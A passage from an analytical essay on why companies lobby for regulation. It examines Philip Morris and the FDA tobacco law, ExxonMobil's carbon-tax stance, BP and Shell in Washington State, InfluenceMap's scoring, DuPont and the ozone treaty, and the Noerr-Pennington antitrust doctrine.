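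Other public health experts thought the law conceded too much to the industry. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, acknowledged its strengths but objected that it barred states from setting their own product standards and gave the industry non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee. The law also required the FDA to consider whether a rule was technically achievable and whether it would create demand for contraband, and they thought these requirements would lead to years of lawsuits. They argued that the health groups had made their deal when Republicans controlled Congress and should have asked for more after the 2008 election. The FDA's commissioner had warned in 2007 that regulation might lead people to think cigarettes were safe.

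Both sides were guessing about what Congress would have passed without Philip Morris's support. The critics were right to hold out if the alternative was a stronger law, but if it was another decade with no law, the health groups had the better case, whatever the company wanted.

### The tests before passage

Researchers began publishing studies of Philip Morris's files several years before the law passed. Even without those files, an analyst in early 2009 had the bill, the white paper, market shares and years of press coverage.

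The burden test, which compares an advocate's costs with its gains, would have suggested that Philip Morris stood to profit. In 2004 the Los Angeles Times' *Philip Morris Image a Tough Sell* reported analysts' view that compliance costs would burden smaller firms more and that Philip Morris would probably gain market share. Rivals said the same, and they would have had little reason to spend money fighting the bill if they thought it would hurt their largest competitor. The size of the gain is uncertain because total sales might have fallen. But the company expected to benefit, as its spokesman, Steven Parrish, had openly written that profit was a driving force behind its support.

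On the threshold test, the bill had no size limit that spared Philip Morris, but its cut-off date had a similar effect. The date separated existing products from future ones, and Philip Morris owned the best-selling existing product. This is evidence of an advantage over newcomers, but weaker evidence of an advantage over Reynolds and Lorillard, whose brands were also existing products.

The consistency test gives a mixed result. Philip Morris had lobbied for FDA legislation for nine years, which is hard to dismiss as a publicity stunt, but it was less supportive of other measures against smoking. In October 2004 the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which had just negotiated the FDA bill with the company, asked why Philip Morris and Reynolds were spending $1.5 million to defeat a cigarette tax increase in Oklahoma. A company can consistently support regulation and oppose taxes, but one willing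 to lose money to reduce smoking would probably not have fought the tax.

Philip Morris did best on the tightening test. The company had defended the continued use of "light" and "ultra light" in its white paper, but it went on supporting legislation that restricted both terms. It kept up its support as passage became likely, although its chief executive expressed reservations about the limits on what companies could say. This persistence rules out, at least by 2009, the theory that the company wanted credit for supporting a bill that would never pass. It is weak evidence of principle, because the burden test had already suggested that the company would gain from a strict law, and the law still guaranteed that cigarettes with nicotine would remain legal.

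An analyst would have concluded that Philip Morris sincerely wanted the bill and expected to profit from it, most likely at the expense of smaller competitors.

### The company's files

For *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, McDaniel and Malone (2005) searched an online library of documents that Philip Morris had released under the 1998 settlement. They began with terms such as "FDA" and "regulatory strategy", then added names and phrases they came across. The search returned more than 18,000 documents. About 3,000 were relevant, and most of those were from 2000 and 2001.

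They found that the main motive was reputation. Parrish told the board in March 2001 that regulation was part of a plan for the public to see Philip Morris as a normal, legitimate company. A poll that month suggested the plan could work. When people learned that the company supported FDA regulation, the share who viewed it unfavourably fell from 50% to 35%. The company also ran 12 focus groups to find out which explanations for its support sounded believable. Participants found business reasons more plausible than moral ones, and the company's messages later emphasised business reasons such as stability and predictability.

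Executives also wanted to avoid a worse law later, because they considered regulation inevitable and expected better terms from the Republican Congress of 2001 than from a future Democratic one. PR Watch's *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing for FDA Regulation*, a critic's account based on the documents, quotes a 1995 company report as already concluding that it was "better to shape the agenda than to stand pat and fight".

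Philip Morris also refused to accept a bill that removed its protection from some lawsuits. A 1965 law prevented states from requiring their own warnings on cigarette packs, and courts had read it as also blocking some damages claims against tobacco companies. When staff working for Senator Bill Frist drafted an FDA bill in 2000 that would have repealed this protection, Philip Morris's chief lobbyist told them that the company would do everything in its power to kill the bill. The company's public white paper did not mention this condition, so an outsider comparing it with successive bills would have missed one of the terms Philip Morris cared about most.

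The files also complicate the consistency test. Parrish told the Washington Post in June 2001 that the company had "significant problems" with a House bill and did not back it. Meanwhile, a public relations firm working with Philip Morris appears to have drafted talking points for the bill's sponsor and a letter to the sponsor's colleagues. The company's public and private positions did differ, but it was hiding support rather than opposition, because it did not want to seem to be dictating terms to Congress.

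A Philip Morris lawyer told a congressman that "it's actually a good thing for the other companies to be opposed", since their opposition would keep the bill from looking pro-tobacco. A consultant wrote in a 2001 memo that Philip Morris had a chance to look like a better corporate citizen than its rivals. But none of the documents that McDaniel and Malone quote gives a larger market share as a reason for supporting regulation. The public evidence pointed to a real advantage, and the tests correctly predicted that the company expected to gain. But the tests put too much weight on harm to rivals and too little on goodwill, which is *R* rather than *B* in the model of an endorsement.

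Executives may have thought about market share even though the search found no such memo. The search terms favoured documents about regulation and image, and executives writing after the 1998 settlement had reason to expect that outsiders would read their files. A more serious problem is that the library held only 115 Philip Morris documents from 2003 and none from 2004, so the files do not show why the company accepted the stricter bill. McDaniel and Malone suspected, based on the company's connections in Congress, that it knew in 2004 that the FDA provisions would not survive negotiations between the two chambers. The company's continued support until 2009 counts somewhat against this.

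Later research has the same limits. *Philip Morris' FDA Gambit* (Givel, 2005) compared the 2004 bill with principles the company had set internally in 1999 and found the bill compatible with almost all of them. This shows that Philip Morris could accept the bill, but not that it dictated the text, which the health groups had also negotiated. *Working to shape what society’s expectations of us should be* (Yang and Malone, 2008) analysed about 375 documents on the company's wider campaign to meet public expectations, and found that the company mostly reworked existing programmes and ignored expectations that might have interfered with its business.

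### After 2009

The law has restricted the industry less than its text suggests. Tobacco companies challenged the FDA's graphic warnings in court, and in August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a delay of the rule, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule*. Smoking has still fallen a long way. Gunther's *Can Big Tobacco redeem itself?* reports that fewer than 10% of American adults smoke and that e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches now make up about half of the tobacco market. Taxes, smoking bans and these newer products all changed over the same period, so the decline can't be credited to the law alone.

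The review of new products affected e-cigarettes most, after the FDA brought them under the law in 2016. Cigarettes that were on sale in early 2007 could stay on the market without review, while makers of e-cigarettes, a probably less harmful substitute, had to apply for permission. That barrier is now weakening. Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice (2026) report in *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* that a looser FDA policy could bring hundreds more vapes and pouches to market, and health groups have sued to stop the policy. Anderson (2026) reports in *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* that in August an appeals court overturned the agency's refusals of more than 1.2 million flavoured vaping products.

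The FDA proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2022 and received 175,000 public comments, 97% of them form letters against the ban. Nearly half of the letters used the same language as campaigns run by Reynolds or by Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, according to The Examination's *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments* (2026). The Biden administration then backed away from the proposal, and menthol cigarettes are still legal. Altria had supported the law that let the FDA ban menthol, but it campaigned against the ban once the agency proposed it. A company can support a regulator and still dispute one of its rules, but Philip Morris had already asked Congress in its 2001 white paper not to let the FDA make cigarettes unappealing to the adults who smoked them.

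## ExxonMobil and the carbon tax: support in principle, opposition to bills

Philip Morris backed a particular bill, and Congress eventually passed it. Some companies instead endorse a policy in principle, then oppose or take no position on each bill that would enact it. The best-known example is ExxonMobil's support for a carbon tax, which charges for each ton of carbon dioxide that a fuel will release.

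This pattern suits a company that wants credit for supporting a carbon tax without having to pay one, since endorsing a policy with no chance of passing carries little risk. It is also consistent with sincere support, because a company that favours a carbon tax might reject every bill it sees if the bills are bad enough.

### From the 2009 speech to the carbon-dividend campaign

ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, spoke in favour of a carbon tax in January 2009, shortly before Barack Obama took office. Congress was about to take up the American Clean Energy and Security Act, usually called Waxman-Markey, the permit-trading bill whose corporate supporters Kennard studied. Tillerson (2009), in *Exxon Mobil CEO Advocates Carbon Tax*, argued that permit trading would create a new "Wall Street" of emissions brokers and require many more officials. He said a carbon tax would be simpler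 and that the government should cut other taxes to offset it. The company made the same comparison in a press release that October, *Global Energy Solutions Require New Technology & Free Markets, Says Tillerson* (2009). By then the House had passed Waxman-Markey by 219 to 212, but the Senate never took it up.

Tillerson had said a tax was better than permit trading, which is different from saying it was better than nothing. MasterResource, a free-market blog, concluded that he had chosen the lesser evil and that his position helped ExxonMobil fight the Waxman-Markey bill. Environmental critics said much the same. ExxonMobil may still have had a commercial reason to prefer the tax. Inside Climate News' *Exxon's Support of a Tax on Carbon* points out that subsidies in the bill would have kept coal competitive with natural gas, one of ExxonMobil's main products. A carbon tax would have hurt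 coal more than gas, because coal releases more carbon dioxide.

In June 2013, after Waxman-Markey had failed, Tillerson said that he "would not support putting a carbon tax in place today" because technology and less intrusive policies were still producing gains. A company that had supported a carbon tax only as a hedge against Waxman-Markey would have done the same.

Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen carbon tax bills between 2009 and 2015. A 2009 bill would have started the tax at $10 a metric ton and raised it by $10 a year. Bills from 2013 and 2015 would have started at $20 and $42. According to Inside Climate News, ExxonMobil published no detailed position on these bills and did not say how high a tax should be. It also gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to the American Legislative Exchange Council, which in 2013 resolved to oppose every state and federal carbon tax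 on fuels for electricity and transport. When Representative Ted Lieu asked ExxonMobil officials in 2015 what they would do if he drafted a bill, they said they would take a look at it.

A company spokesman wrote that executives had promoted the tax in "countless private briefings" with members of Congress. An official at Citizens' Climate Lobby, a group that campaigns for a carbon tax, gave ExxonMobil the benefit of the doubt because a tax would make the company's future costs more predictable. Some of the bills also did not meet the company's one stated condition. The 2013 bill, for example, would have put 40% of its revenue into renewable energy instead of returning it to the public. But ExxonMobil did not publicly give this as its reason for staying out.

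In October 2018 ExxonMobil finally put money behind a specific carbon tax plan. Argus Media's *ExxonMobil throws $1mn into carbon tax push* reports that it pledged $1 million over two years to Americans for Carbon Dividends, the advocacy arm of the Climate Leadership Council. ExxonMobil was a founding member of the council, which wanted a tax starting at $40 a ton, with the revenue returned to Americans as a monthly dividend.

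The plan included terms that an oil company would like. According to Citizens' Climate Lobby's *The Climate Leadership Council's Carbon Dividends Plan*, the plan would have limited existing regulation of stationary emission sources, such as power plants, although the details were unknown. Until September 2019, it also included immunity from certain lawsuits. ExxonMobil remained a member for nearly two years after the council dropped the immunity, so legal protection was probably not its only reason for joining.

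The council's tax was less demanding than it looked. It would have risen by 5% a year before inflation, while the tax in a competing House bill, the Energy Innovation Act, started at $15 a ton and rose by $10 a year. The House bill's tax would have been cheaper for the first four years. In the fifth year it would have been $55 a ton, compared with about $49 under the council's plan, and in the eleventh $115, compared with about $65. An oil company could therefore have preferred the council's plan, despite its higher opening price, because it would cost less later.

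### The McCoy recording

In May 2021, reporters from Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's investigative unit, posed as recruitment consultants and interviewed Keith McCoy, a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist, over Zoom. Unearthed's *Inside Exxon’s playbook* quotes him as saying that nobody was going to propose "a tax on all Americans" and "the cynical side of me says ...", but that supporting a carbon tax gave the company a talking point when people asked what ExxonMobil was for. Asked whether the calculation was that the tax would never happen, he agreed that it would not. He also called the position an effective advocacy tool and a way of telling members of Congress to "put up or shut up".

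Darren Woods, the company's current chief executive, replied within days in *Our position on climate policy and carbon pricing*. He called the comments "disturbing and inaccurate" and said that a price on carbon was essential to reaching net zero emissions. A spokesman said that McCoy had not helped develop the company's policy positions. Offshore Engineer's *Exxon Lobbyist Duped by Greenpeace Says Climate Policy was a Ploy* also carried an apology from McCoy.

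Republicans on the House Oversight Committee objected to how Greenpeace had obtained and presented the interview. They asked for the full unedited video and transcript that August (House Oversight Committee Republicans, 2021). At a hearing in October, their senior member called the published eight-minute clip "deceptively recorded and edited" (transcript in House Oversight Committee, *Fueling the Climate Crisis*, 2022).

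Editing could have removed some qualifications, but it doesn't easily explain McCoy's account of the tax's prospects, which the company hardly disputed. Woods acknowledged "some resistance" to a carbon tax and said that ExxonMobil was discussing other options. The main disagreement is over whether the company wanted the tax. McCoy had lobbied Congress for ExxonMobil for eight years, according to Channel 4 News (2021), which broadcast the recording, so he was well placed to know how the company's lobbyists used its position on the tax. He is a weaker witness to why Tillerson adopted that position four years before McCoy began lobbying for the company.

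One of McCoy's answers fits a more sincere motive. When the reporter asked whether supporting the tax made it easier to oppose harsher rules, McCoy nodded, but he complained that when Congress could not pass a large bill, regulators went after the industry through leases, pipelines and royalties, which he called "death by 1,000 cuts". A company with that worry might really want the tax to pass, though still out of self-interest, because it would prefer one predictable tax to many separate rules.

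The Climate Leadership Council suspended ExxonMobil in August 2021. The company called the decision "disappointing and counterproductive" and promised to keep promoting carbon pricing (Argus Media, *ExxonMobil suspended from climate group*). It was still publicly urging a carbon price that December (S&P Global, 2021).

Democratic staff on the House Oversight Committee then checked ExxonMobil's lobbying reports for evidence of its support for a carbon tax. Their *Analysis of the Fossil Fuel Industry’s Legislative Lobbying and Capital Expenditures* (2021) counted an "instance" each time the company or an outside firm named a bill in a quarterly report. Of 3,292 instances between 2011 and 2021, only 18, or 0.55%, concerned carbon-pricing bills.

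That percentage is less damning than it seems. ExxonMobil lobbied on 933 bills, an average of 3.5 instances each, so 18 instances is typical for about five bills. Private briefings about carbon taxes in general would not have counted unless the report named a bill. But the filings do not show which side the company took, so even the 18 instances may not have been support. The spending is easier to interpret. ExxonMobil spent more than $119 million on federal lobbying over the period, or roughly $11 million a year, compared with $500,000 a year for the carbon-dividend campaign.

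### BP in Washington State

BP also supported carbon pricing in general. Before the Paris climate talks in 2015 it joined five other companies in calling for a global carbon price, and it was another founding member of the Climate Leadership Council. In 2018 voters in Washington State rejected Initiative 1631, which would have charged large polluters $15 per ton of carbon dioxide and raised the fee by $2 a year. The Intercept (2018) reports that BP spent $13 million to defeat it, about as much as the company spent on two years of federal lobbying.

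BP said the initiative was badly designed. According to Planetizen's *IPCC Report Sways Microsoft to Endorse Carbon Fee Initiative on Washington Ballot* (2018), its main complaint was that the fee exempted six of the state's ten largest stationary emitters, including a coal-fired power plant. The complaint was reasonable, and BP also had an obvious financial interest in making it, because it owned the state's largest refinery, which would have had to pay the fee.

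In January 2020, BP launched an advertising campaign for a carbon price in Washington State and asked legislators to pass Senate Bill 5981, The Chronicle reported. The bill would have capped the state's emissions, lowered the cap over time and raised money by selling pollution allowances. According to a news article in BP's files, the bill's supporters considered it broader than the 2018 fee because it dropped many of the exemptions BP had complained about.

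BP campaigned for a 2020 bill that largely fixed the defect it had named in 2018, which is good evidence that its earlier objection was at least partly sincere. Another explanation is that BP expected Washington to price carbon sooner or later and wanted the version that spread the cost over more companies. Both may be true, and either would mean that BP wanted the 2020 bill to pass.

BP looks worse on methane, a greenhouse gas that leaks from natural gas wells and pipelines. *Denial, Disinformation, and Doublespeak* (2024), a report by House Oversight Committee Democrats and the Senate Budget Committee, quotes a 2019 email in which a BP executive described the legal theory for rolling back federal methane rules as "aligned with our thinking". When the government completed the rollback in 2020, BP said publicly that it disagreed. Democratic congressional staff obtained the email and chose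 which documents the report would highlight.

Shell took a third position on the Washington fee. Its chief executive said the company could not support such an imperfect design but would not fight it either, according to The Chronicle. Yet Shell gave money to the Western States Petroleum Association, which passed it on to the campaign against the fee. In a 2018 internal email, a Shell media manager wrote that the company had wanted to remain a "global champion for a carbon price while appearing neutral" on the vote. To anyone who read only the chief executive's statement, Shell would have seemed more consistent than BP, which opposed the fee openly.

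### Separating a bad bill from an excuse

A company can believe in a carbon tax and still object to every bill that contains one, because bills come with exemptions, spending plans and rates that have little to do with the case for the tax. Four kinds of evidence help show whether such objections are genuine.

One sign of principled support is published draft text. A company that thinks every existing bill is flawed can write a better one that specifies the rate, who pays and where the money goes. ExxonMobil endorsed a carbon tax for nearly a decade without naming a rate, and the plan it then funded was still an outline.

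Another is a list of amendments that would win the company's support. A company that says only "We would take a look at it" has not committed to anything. BP's complaint about exemptions was similar to a list of amendments, because legislators could address it and observers could see what BP did next.

Spending shows how much a company cares about the result. BP spent $13 million on defeating a $15 carbon fee while belonging to a group that wanted a $40 one. In 2026 the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that opposes ExxonMobil's climate policies, accused the company of lobbying for limits on the carbon emitted in making products. ExxonMobil had bought Denbury for $4.9 billion, which gave it the largest US network of carbon dioxide pipelines, and such limits would bring those pipelines customers. If the accusation is right, ExxonMobil works harder for climate rules that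 would earn it money than for those that would not.

The most informative evidence comes from the tightening test, which looks at what a company does when a government is about to act. In March 2021 ExxonMobil appears to have led a group of companies that privately lobbied a vice-president of the European Commission over the Dutch government's carbon tax on industry. Their letter, which came out through a freedom-of-information request according to InfluenceMap's *ExxonMobil’s Climate Lobbying Remains Counter to Paris Goals*, warned of severe economic damage. ExxonMobil could have argued that a tax in one small country would only move factories across the border. Tillerson had asked in 2009 for a standard that applied to all nations, but a company that accepts only a worldwide tax will rarely have to pay one.

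The American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's main trade association, endorsed carbon pricing that same month. In September, it and more than 130 other groups wrote to a Senate committee opposing a proposed fee on methane emissions, as DeSmog's *Oil Industry Wages Major Lobbying Campaign to Kill Proposed Methane Fee* (2021) describes. A methane fee differs from a carbon tax, but it also puts a price on a greenhouse gas, and this one had a real chance of becoming law.

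### How InfluenceMap scores lobbying

InfluenceMap, a think tank, tries to make such comparisons systematically for hundreds of companies and trade associations. It gathers evidence from company reports, social media, comments to regulators, executives' statements and news coverage. Its analysts sort each item by topic and compare it with an outside benchmark for that topic, such as the findings of the UN's climate science panel. They rate the item from −2 for strong opposition to +2 for strong support. In InfluenceMap's examples, a statement supporting renewable energy legislation scores +1, and a letter urging a policymaker to adopt emissions standards scores +2.

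The scores feed into an Organization Score for the company's own lobbying. Recent evidence counts more, and InfluenceMap discards anything older than five years. A separate Relationship Score covers the company's trade associations. The two scores determine an overall performance band, where anything below 50% indicates increasingly obstructive lobbying.

A third number, from 1 to 100, measures how actively the company lobbies in either direction. InfluenceMap's *About our Scores* treats scores above 12 as active and above 25 as highly active or strategic. Companies below 5 get no Organization Score because they lobby too little to be judged. InfluenceMap's *Corporate Climate Policy Engagement Leaders, 2023* found that only 27 companies worldwide met its standards for leadership on direct lobbying, trade associations and intensity.

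These scores measure agreement with the goals of the Paris climate agreement, not with the company's public statements. A company that openly opposed all climate policy would score badly despite being consistent. InfluenceMap also checks consistency more closely by reviewing companies' own disclosures about their lobbying. Its analysts compare what a company has disclosed with the lobbying they have found, and grade the match as met, partly met or not met (InfluenceMap, 2024).

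One objection is that much of the result depends on the choice of benchmark. InfluenceMap replies that it takes its benchmarks from outside authorities rather than setting its own. That helps justify the policy goal, but experts who share that goal can still disagree about a particular bill. BP's campaign against the Washington fee would presumably count as opposition even if BP was right about the exemptions.

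Coverage is also uneven. InfluenceMap's *Corporate Climate Policy Footprint* (2021) acknowledges that poor transparency limited its work in China, India and Brazil. Changes in method can affect scores too. When InfluenceMap added land-use policy in October 2022, it warned that this might change some companies' results, though it initially gave the new material a low weight.

A single score can also hide a pattern of supporting a policy in principle while opposing bills. In a simple average, two supportive statements at +1 each would cancel out one hostile letter at −2, even if the company made the statements on its website and sent the letter a week before a vote. InfluenceMap publishes the scored items behind its totals, as Future 500's *Demystifying InfluenceMap* notes, so a reader can look up which bill each one concerned and how close it was to passing.

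## DuPont and the ozone treaty, and whether motive matters

ExxonMobil never had to pay the US carbon tax it endorsed, but the chemical company DuPont backed a treaty that abolished one of its own products, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). DuPont had spent more than a decade resisting limits on CFCs, which destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. When it backed the treaty, it probably expected to make money from it. Few people now doubt that the treaty was worth having, so the case is useful for asking whether a company's motive matters when the rule it supports is a good one.

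### From resistance to phase-out

DuPont sold CFCs under the name Freon for refrigerators, aerosol cans, insulating foam and cleaning electronics. By the mid-1970s it owned more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which breaks down ozone. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont then promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, and asked Congress to wait two or three years for that research. It also warned that industries connected to CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed 200,000 people. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace campaign paper, quotes a 1975 trade magazine in which the company's chairman called the ozone theory "a load of rubbish".

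Consumers and retailers acted against CFC aerosols before the government did. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, other large brands followed, and federal agencies then banned most aerosol uses. European manufacturers kept selling CFCs for spray cans, and US producers lost an estimated 20% of the global market. The US producers had more factories than they needed, and inflation-adjusted CFC prices stayed flat for more than a decade.

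In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to regulate the remaining uses of CFCs, and DuPont helped to found a trade association to oppose the proposal. The threat of regulation soon faded, as new scientific reports lowered the predicted loss of ozone from at least 10% to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes, which cost more than CFCs and would not sell while CFCs were legal.

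British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In June 1986, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled the effects of rising CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Senior managers accepted their conclusion that production should not rise further, and that September DuPont publicly backed international limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in production by the end of the century. DuPont supported the treaty but still said the science did not justify an immediate reduction.

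Three US senators then asked DuPont to honour its old promise to stop production. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused, saying the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists that NASA had convened, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs entirely.

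### Profit and science as explanations

Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont supported regulation mainly because it expected to earn more from substitutes than from CFCs. The two most common CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, and DuPont had to give its large customers heavy discounts. The company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Making them required sophisticated engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars in investment, so few competitors could do it. Refrigerator manufacturers could bear the higher price because coolant was a small part of a refrigerator's cost. But nobody would pay it voluntarily, so DuPont needed governments to restrict the cheaper CFCs.

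DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had no influence on the company's decision to abandon CFCs, contrary to the popular account that it did so because its patents were running out. The profit explanation does not depend on patents.

DuPont said it followed the science. Dwight Bedsole, a DuPont manager, told Congress that no one discussed the financial effect during the week of the 1988 decision, "Not one time." Heckert said the company had waited for hard evidence and acted as soon as it appeared. The dates partly support him, since the company reversed itself 20 days after refusing the senators and nine days after the panel reported.

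Bedsole's statement could be true and still be weak evidence of DuPont's motive, because managers had already worked out the commercial consequences in 1986. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the 1988 announcement only accelerated a transition that had begun two years earlier. They add that DuPont's officials knew the panel's findings would bring stricter rules, and that the company's vice-president for external affairs wanted it to announce first and get most of the credit.

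This account does not easily explain the refusal of 4 March. If DuPont had already decided to leave the business and wanted praise for it, three senators had just given it an ideal opportunity. Something changed in the next three weeks, and the panel's report is the most obvious explanation. Nor does the profit explanation easily account for why DuPont fought a ban in 1980, when substitutes were also expensive and a ban would also have created a market for them.

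New evidence therefore explains the timing better than profit does. But each new finding also made regulation more likely, and even a company indifferent to the ozone layer would have responded to that. By 1986, Steed believed that strict US rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. Profit better explains which rules DuPont wanted. DuPont wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years when the EPA wanted ten, and it preferred a weaker international treaty to a stricter domestic law. Its support also depended on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage.

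DuPont fails the burden test because it expected to make more from the treaty than it would cost. The treaty had no size limit that favoured DuPont, but small producers, especially in developing countries, could not afford to make the substitutes. When governments met in London in 1990 to strengthen the treaty, they created a fund to help developing countries but rejected mandatory licensing of the technology. On consistency, DuPont had openly supported US laws on toxic chemicals and hazardous waste but resisted particular rules on its own products.

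DuPont did well on the tightening test for CFCs. In 1991 its executives encouraged the EPA to speed up the phase-out. They were much less enthusiastic about limits on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), substitutes that damage ozone less than CFCs but still damage it. DuPont had planned to meet as much as 40% of future demand with HCFCs, and it told Congress that refrigeration could not do without them. Its argument was reasonable, because customers with no substitute might have kept using CFCs for longer. Still, protecting ozone conflicted with selling HCFCs, and DuPont defended HCFCs, though by 1991 it had accepted regulation of the most damaging ones.

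### What the treaty achieved

Governments repeatedly tightened the Montreal Protocol, first requiring a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000 and then moving the deadline for industrialised countries to 1996. Every member of the United Nations has ratified it, and countries have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. The treaty's 2022 scientific assessment, from the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, the treaty has also slowed global warming.

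The treaty has had failures. Emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, and scientists traced the rise largely to eastern China. American farmers won exemptions that let them use methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting pesticide, for more than a decade after the 2005 deadline. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a family of CFC substitutes, spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce them too.

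DuPont's returns were less certain than its planners had hoped. Electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning, or to processes that needed no cleaning, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress put a windfall tax on CFCs and set a date for banning the most widely used HCFC.

### The case for ignoring motive

On one view, DuPont's reasons for supporting the Montreal Protocol should not have affected anyone's opinion of the treaty. Chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone at the same rate no matter who lobbied to limit them. Rejecting a rule because of who asked for it is the *genetic fallacy*, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for and against it. DuPont did stand to profit from the treaty, but anyone who opposed it for that reason in 1987 would have been wrong about its merits.

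Almost every rule makes somebody richer. A law that requires smoke alarms is good for the companies that sell them. If that counted against a law, hardly any law would survive, and a company could defeat a bill simply by endorsing it.

Motives are also harder to establish than effects. Scholars can still argue about what DuPont's managers were thinking in March 1988, while scientists can measure the chlorine in the stratosphere. Legislators have limited time, and judging a company's sincerity leaves them less of it for the text of the bill.

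A selfish supporter is not obviously worse than a principled one. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that regulators should seek out and recruit companies that would gain from environmental rules, forming what they call coalitions of "the green and the greedy". Governments needed DuPont to invest heavily in substitutes, and the prospect of profit gave it a reason to. A legislator who insisted on pure motives would have rejected the treaty's most useful corporate ally.

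This view is hard to fault when the question is whether a rule is good. But legislators, journalists and voters often have to take a position on a rule before they know whether it is good, and they rely partly on what companies tell them.

### Where motive still matters

A legislator who cannot follow the chemistry has to trust somebody, so it matters what the speaker stands to gain. The legislator can discount the word of a witness who has money at stake without committing the fallacy of dismissing an argument because of who made it, since the witness is asking to be believed without offering proof.

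Whether a profit motive discredits a company depends on which of its claims is in doubt. DuPont's endorsement in 1986 implied both that substitutes for CFCs were feasible and that CFCs threatened the ozone layer. Outsiders could not easily judge whether substitutes were feasible, since the producers had done the research. DuPont's profit motive made it more believable on this point, because it could not make money from substitutes that did not work. The industry's admission that it could develop them within about five years greatly strengthened the case for a phase-out. The endorsement was weaker evidence that CFCs threatened the ozone layer, since DuPont would have gained from restrictions even if the danger was small. Governments could consult independent scientists about the danger and did not need DuPont's opinion.

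Knowing a company's motive also helps readers decide which parts of a long bill or treaty to check first, including parts that few people read. Anyone who knew in 1990 that DuPont was investing in HCFCs would have checked how the proposed law treated them. DuPont warned Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies could soon replace HCFCs in every use, but Congress limited HCFCs anyway. Someone who would judge rules only on their merits could fairly reply that Congress should have examined HCFCs whoever made them. But Congress cannot examine everything equally closely, and learning a company's motive takes little effort.

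Motive probably matters most for predicting what a company will do next. DuPont's record from 1974 to 1991 is hard to explain if the firm had a settled view about ozone. It pledged to follow the evidence, stopped its research on substitutes when the threat of regulation faded, and resumed when the threat returned. In 1988, an observer who believed DuPont had become an environmentalist company would have expected it to welcome limits on HCFCs, while one who thought it wanted to sell substitutes would have predicted its resistance. The pattern continued after DuPont spun off its refrigerant business in 2015 as Chemours, which supported cutting HFCs and had newer refrigerants to sell in their place.

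A binding law makes such predictions less important, because a company has to comply whether or not it still likes the rule. But governments amend laws, and agencies fill in the details for years afterwards. Altria, for example, later campaigned against a menthol ban.

Finally, people may reasonably hesitate to let a company write technical standards it would profit from. The DuPont case gives this worry only limited support. McFarland was the one industry scientist on the Ozone Trends Panel, and there is no sign that he softened its findings. He and Steed recommended almost eliminating CFC production as soon as the panel released its study. Through the chemical industry's trade association, DuPont had also helped build the system for reporting CFC production, which its scientists then used to show that production was rising. Other scientists could check DuPont's contribution to the panel's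 work. Its statements about how much HCFC the refrigeration industry needed were harder to check, so its commercial interest was a better reason to treat them with caution.

### Lobbying and antitrust law

US antitrust law protects companies that lobby for selfish reasons. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), trucking companies sued a group of railroads that had campaigned for laws to restrict trucking. The railroads had hidden their role by making the publicity appear to come from independent groups. The Supreme Court ruled for the railroads, holding that the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, does not apply to genuine attempts to influence legislation, even if the lobbyists' only purpose is to harm their competitors. The justices reasoned that governments need citizens to say what they want, and that people often speak up because they hope to gain.

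*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended this protection to lobbying of executive agencies. A small coal company alleged that the miners' union and the large coal companies had persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for firms selling coal to a federal power producer, so that small mines could not compete. The Court held that such lobbying was lawful, even though it is almost a textbook case of raising rivals' costs. But the protection did not cover private deals, so the union could be liable if it had agreed with the large companies to impose the same wages on the small ones.

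The *Noerr-Pennington doctrine*, named after these cases, has an exception for shams, in which a company uses the petitioning process itself to hurt a rival and does not care about the outcome. For example, it might file baseless objections to a competitor's permit to delay it. In 1993 the Supreme Court held that judges should consider the motive for a lawsuit only after finding that no reasonable litigant could have expected it to succeed. Lobbying for a bill in the hope of bankrupting competitors is not a sham, because the company wants the bill to pass.

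The protection is also weaker when companies lobby a private body. The National Fire Protection Association published a model electrical code that many governments routinely adopted as law. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in the code. The steel companies, which had argued that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes, won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) that they were not immune, since people with an economic interest in the result had voted on a private standard. An AI company that helped to write an industry safety standard could also lack immunity.

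### The suit over slowing AI development

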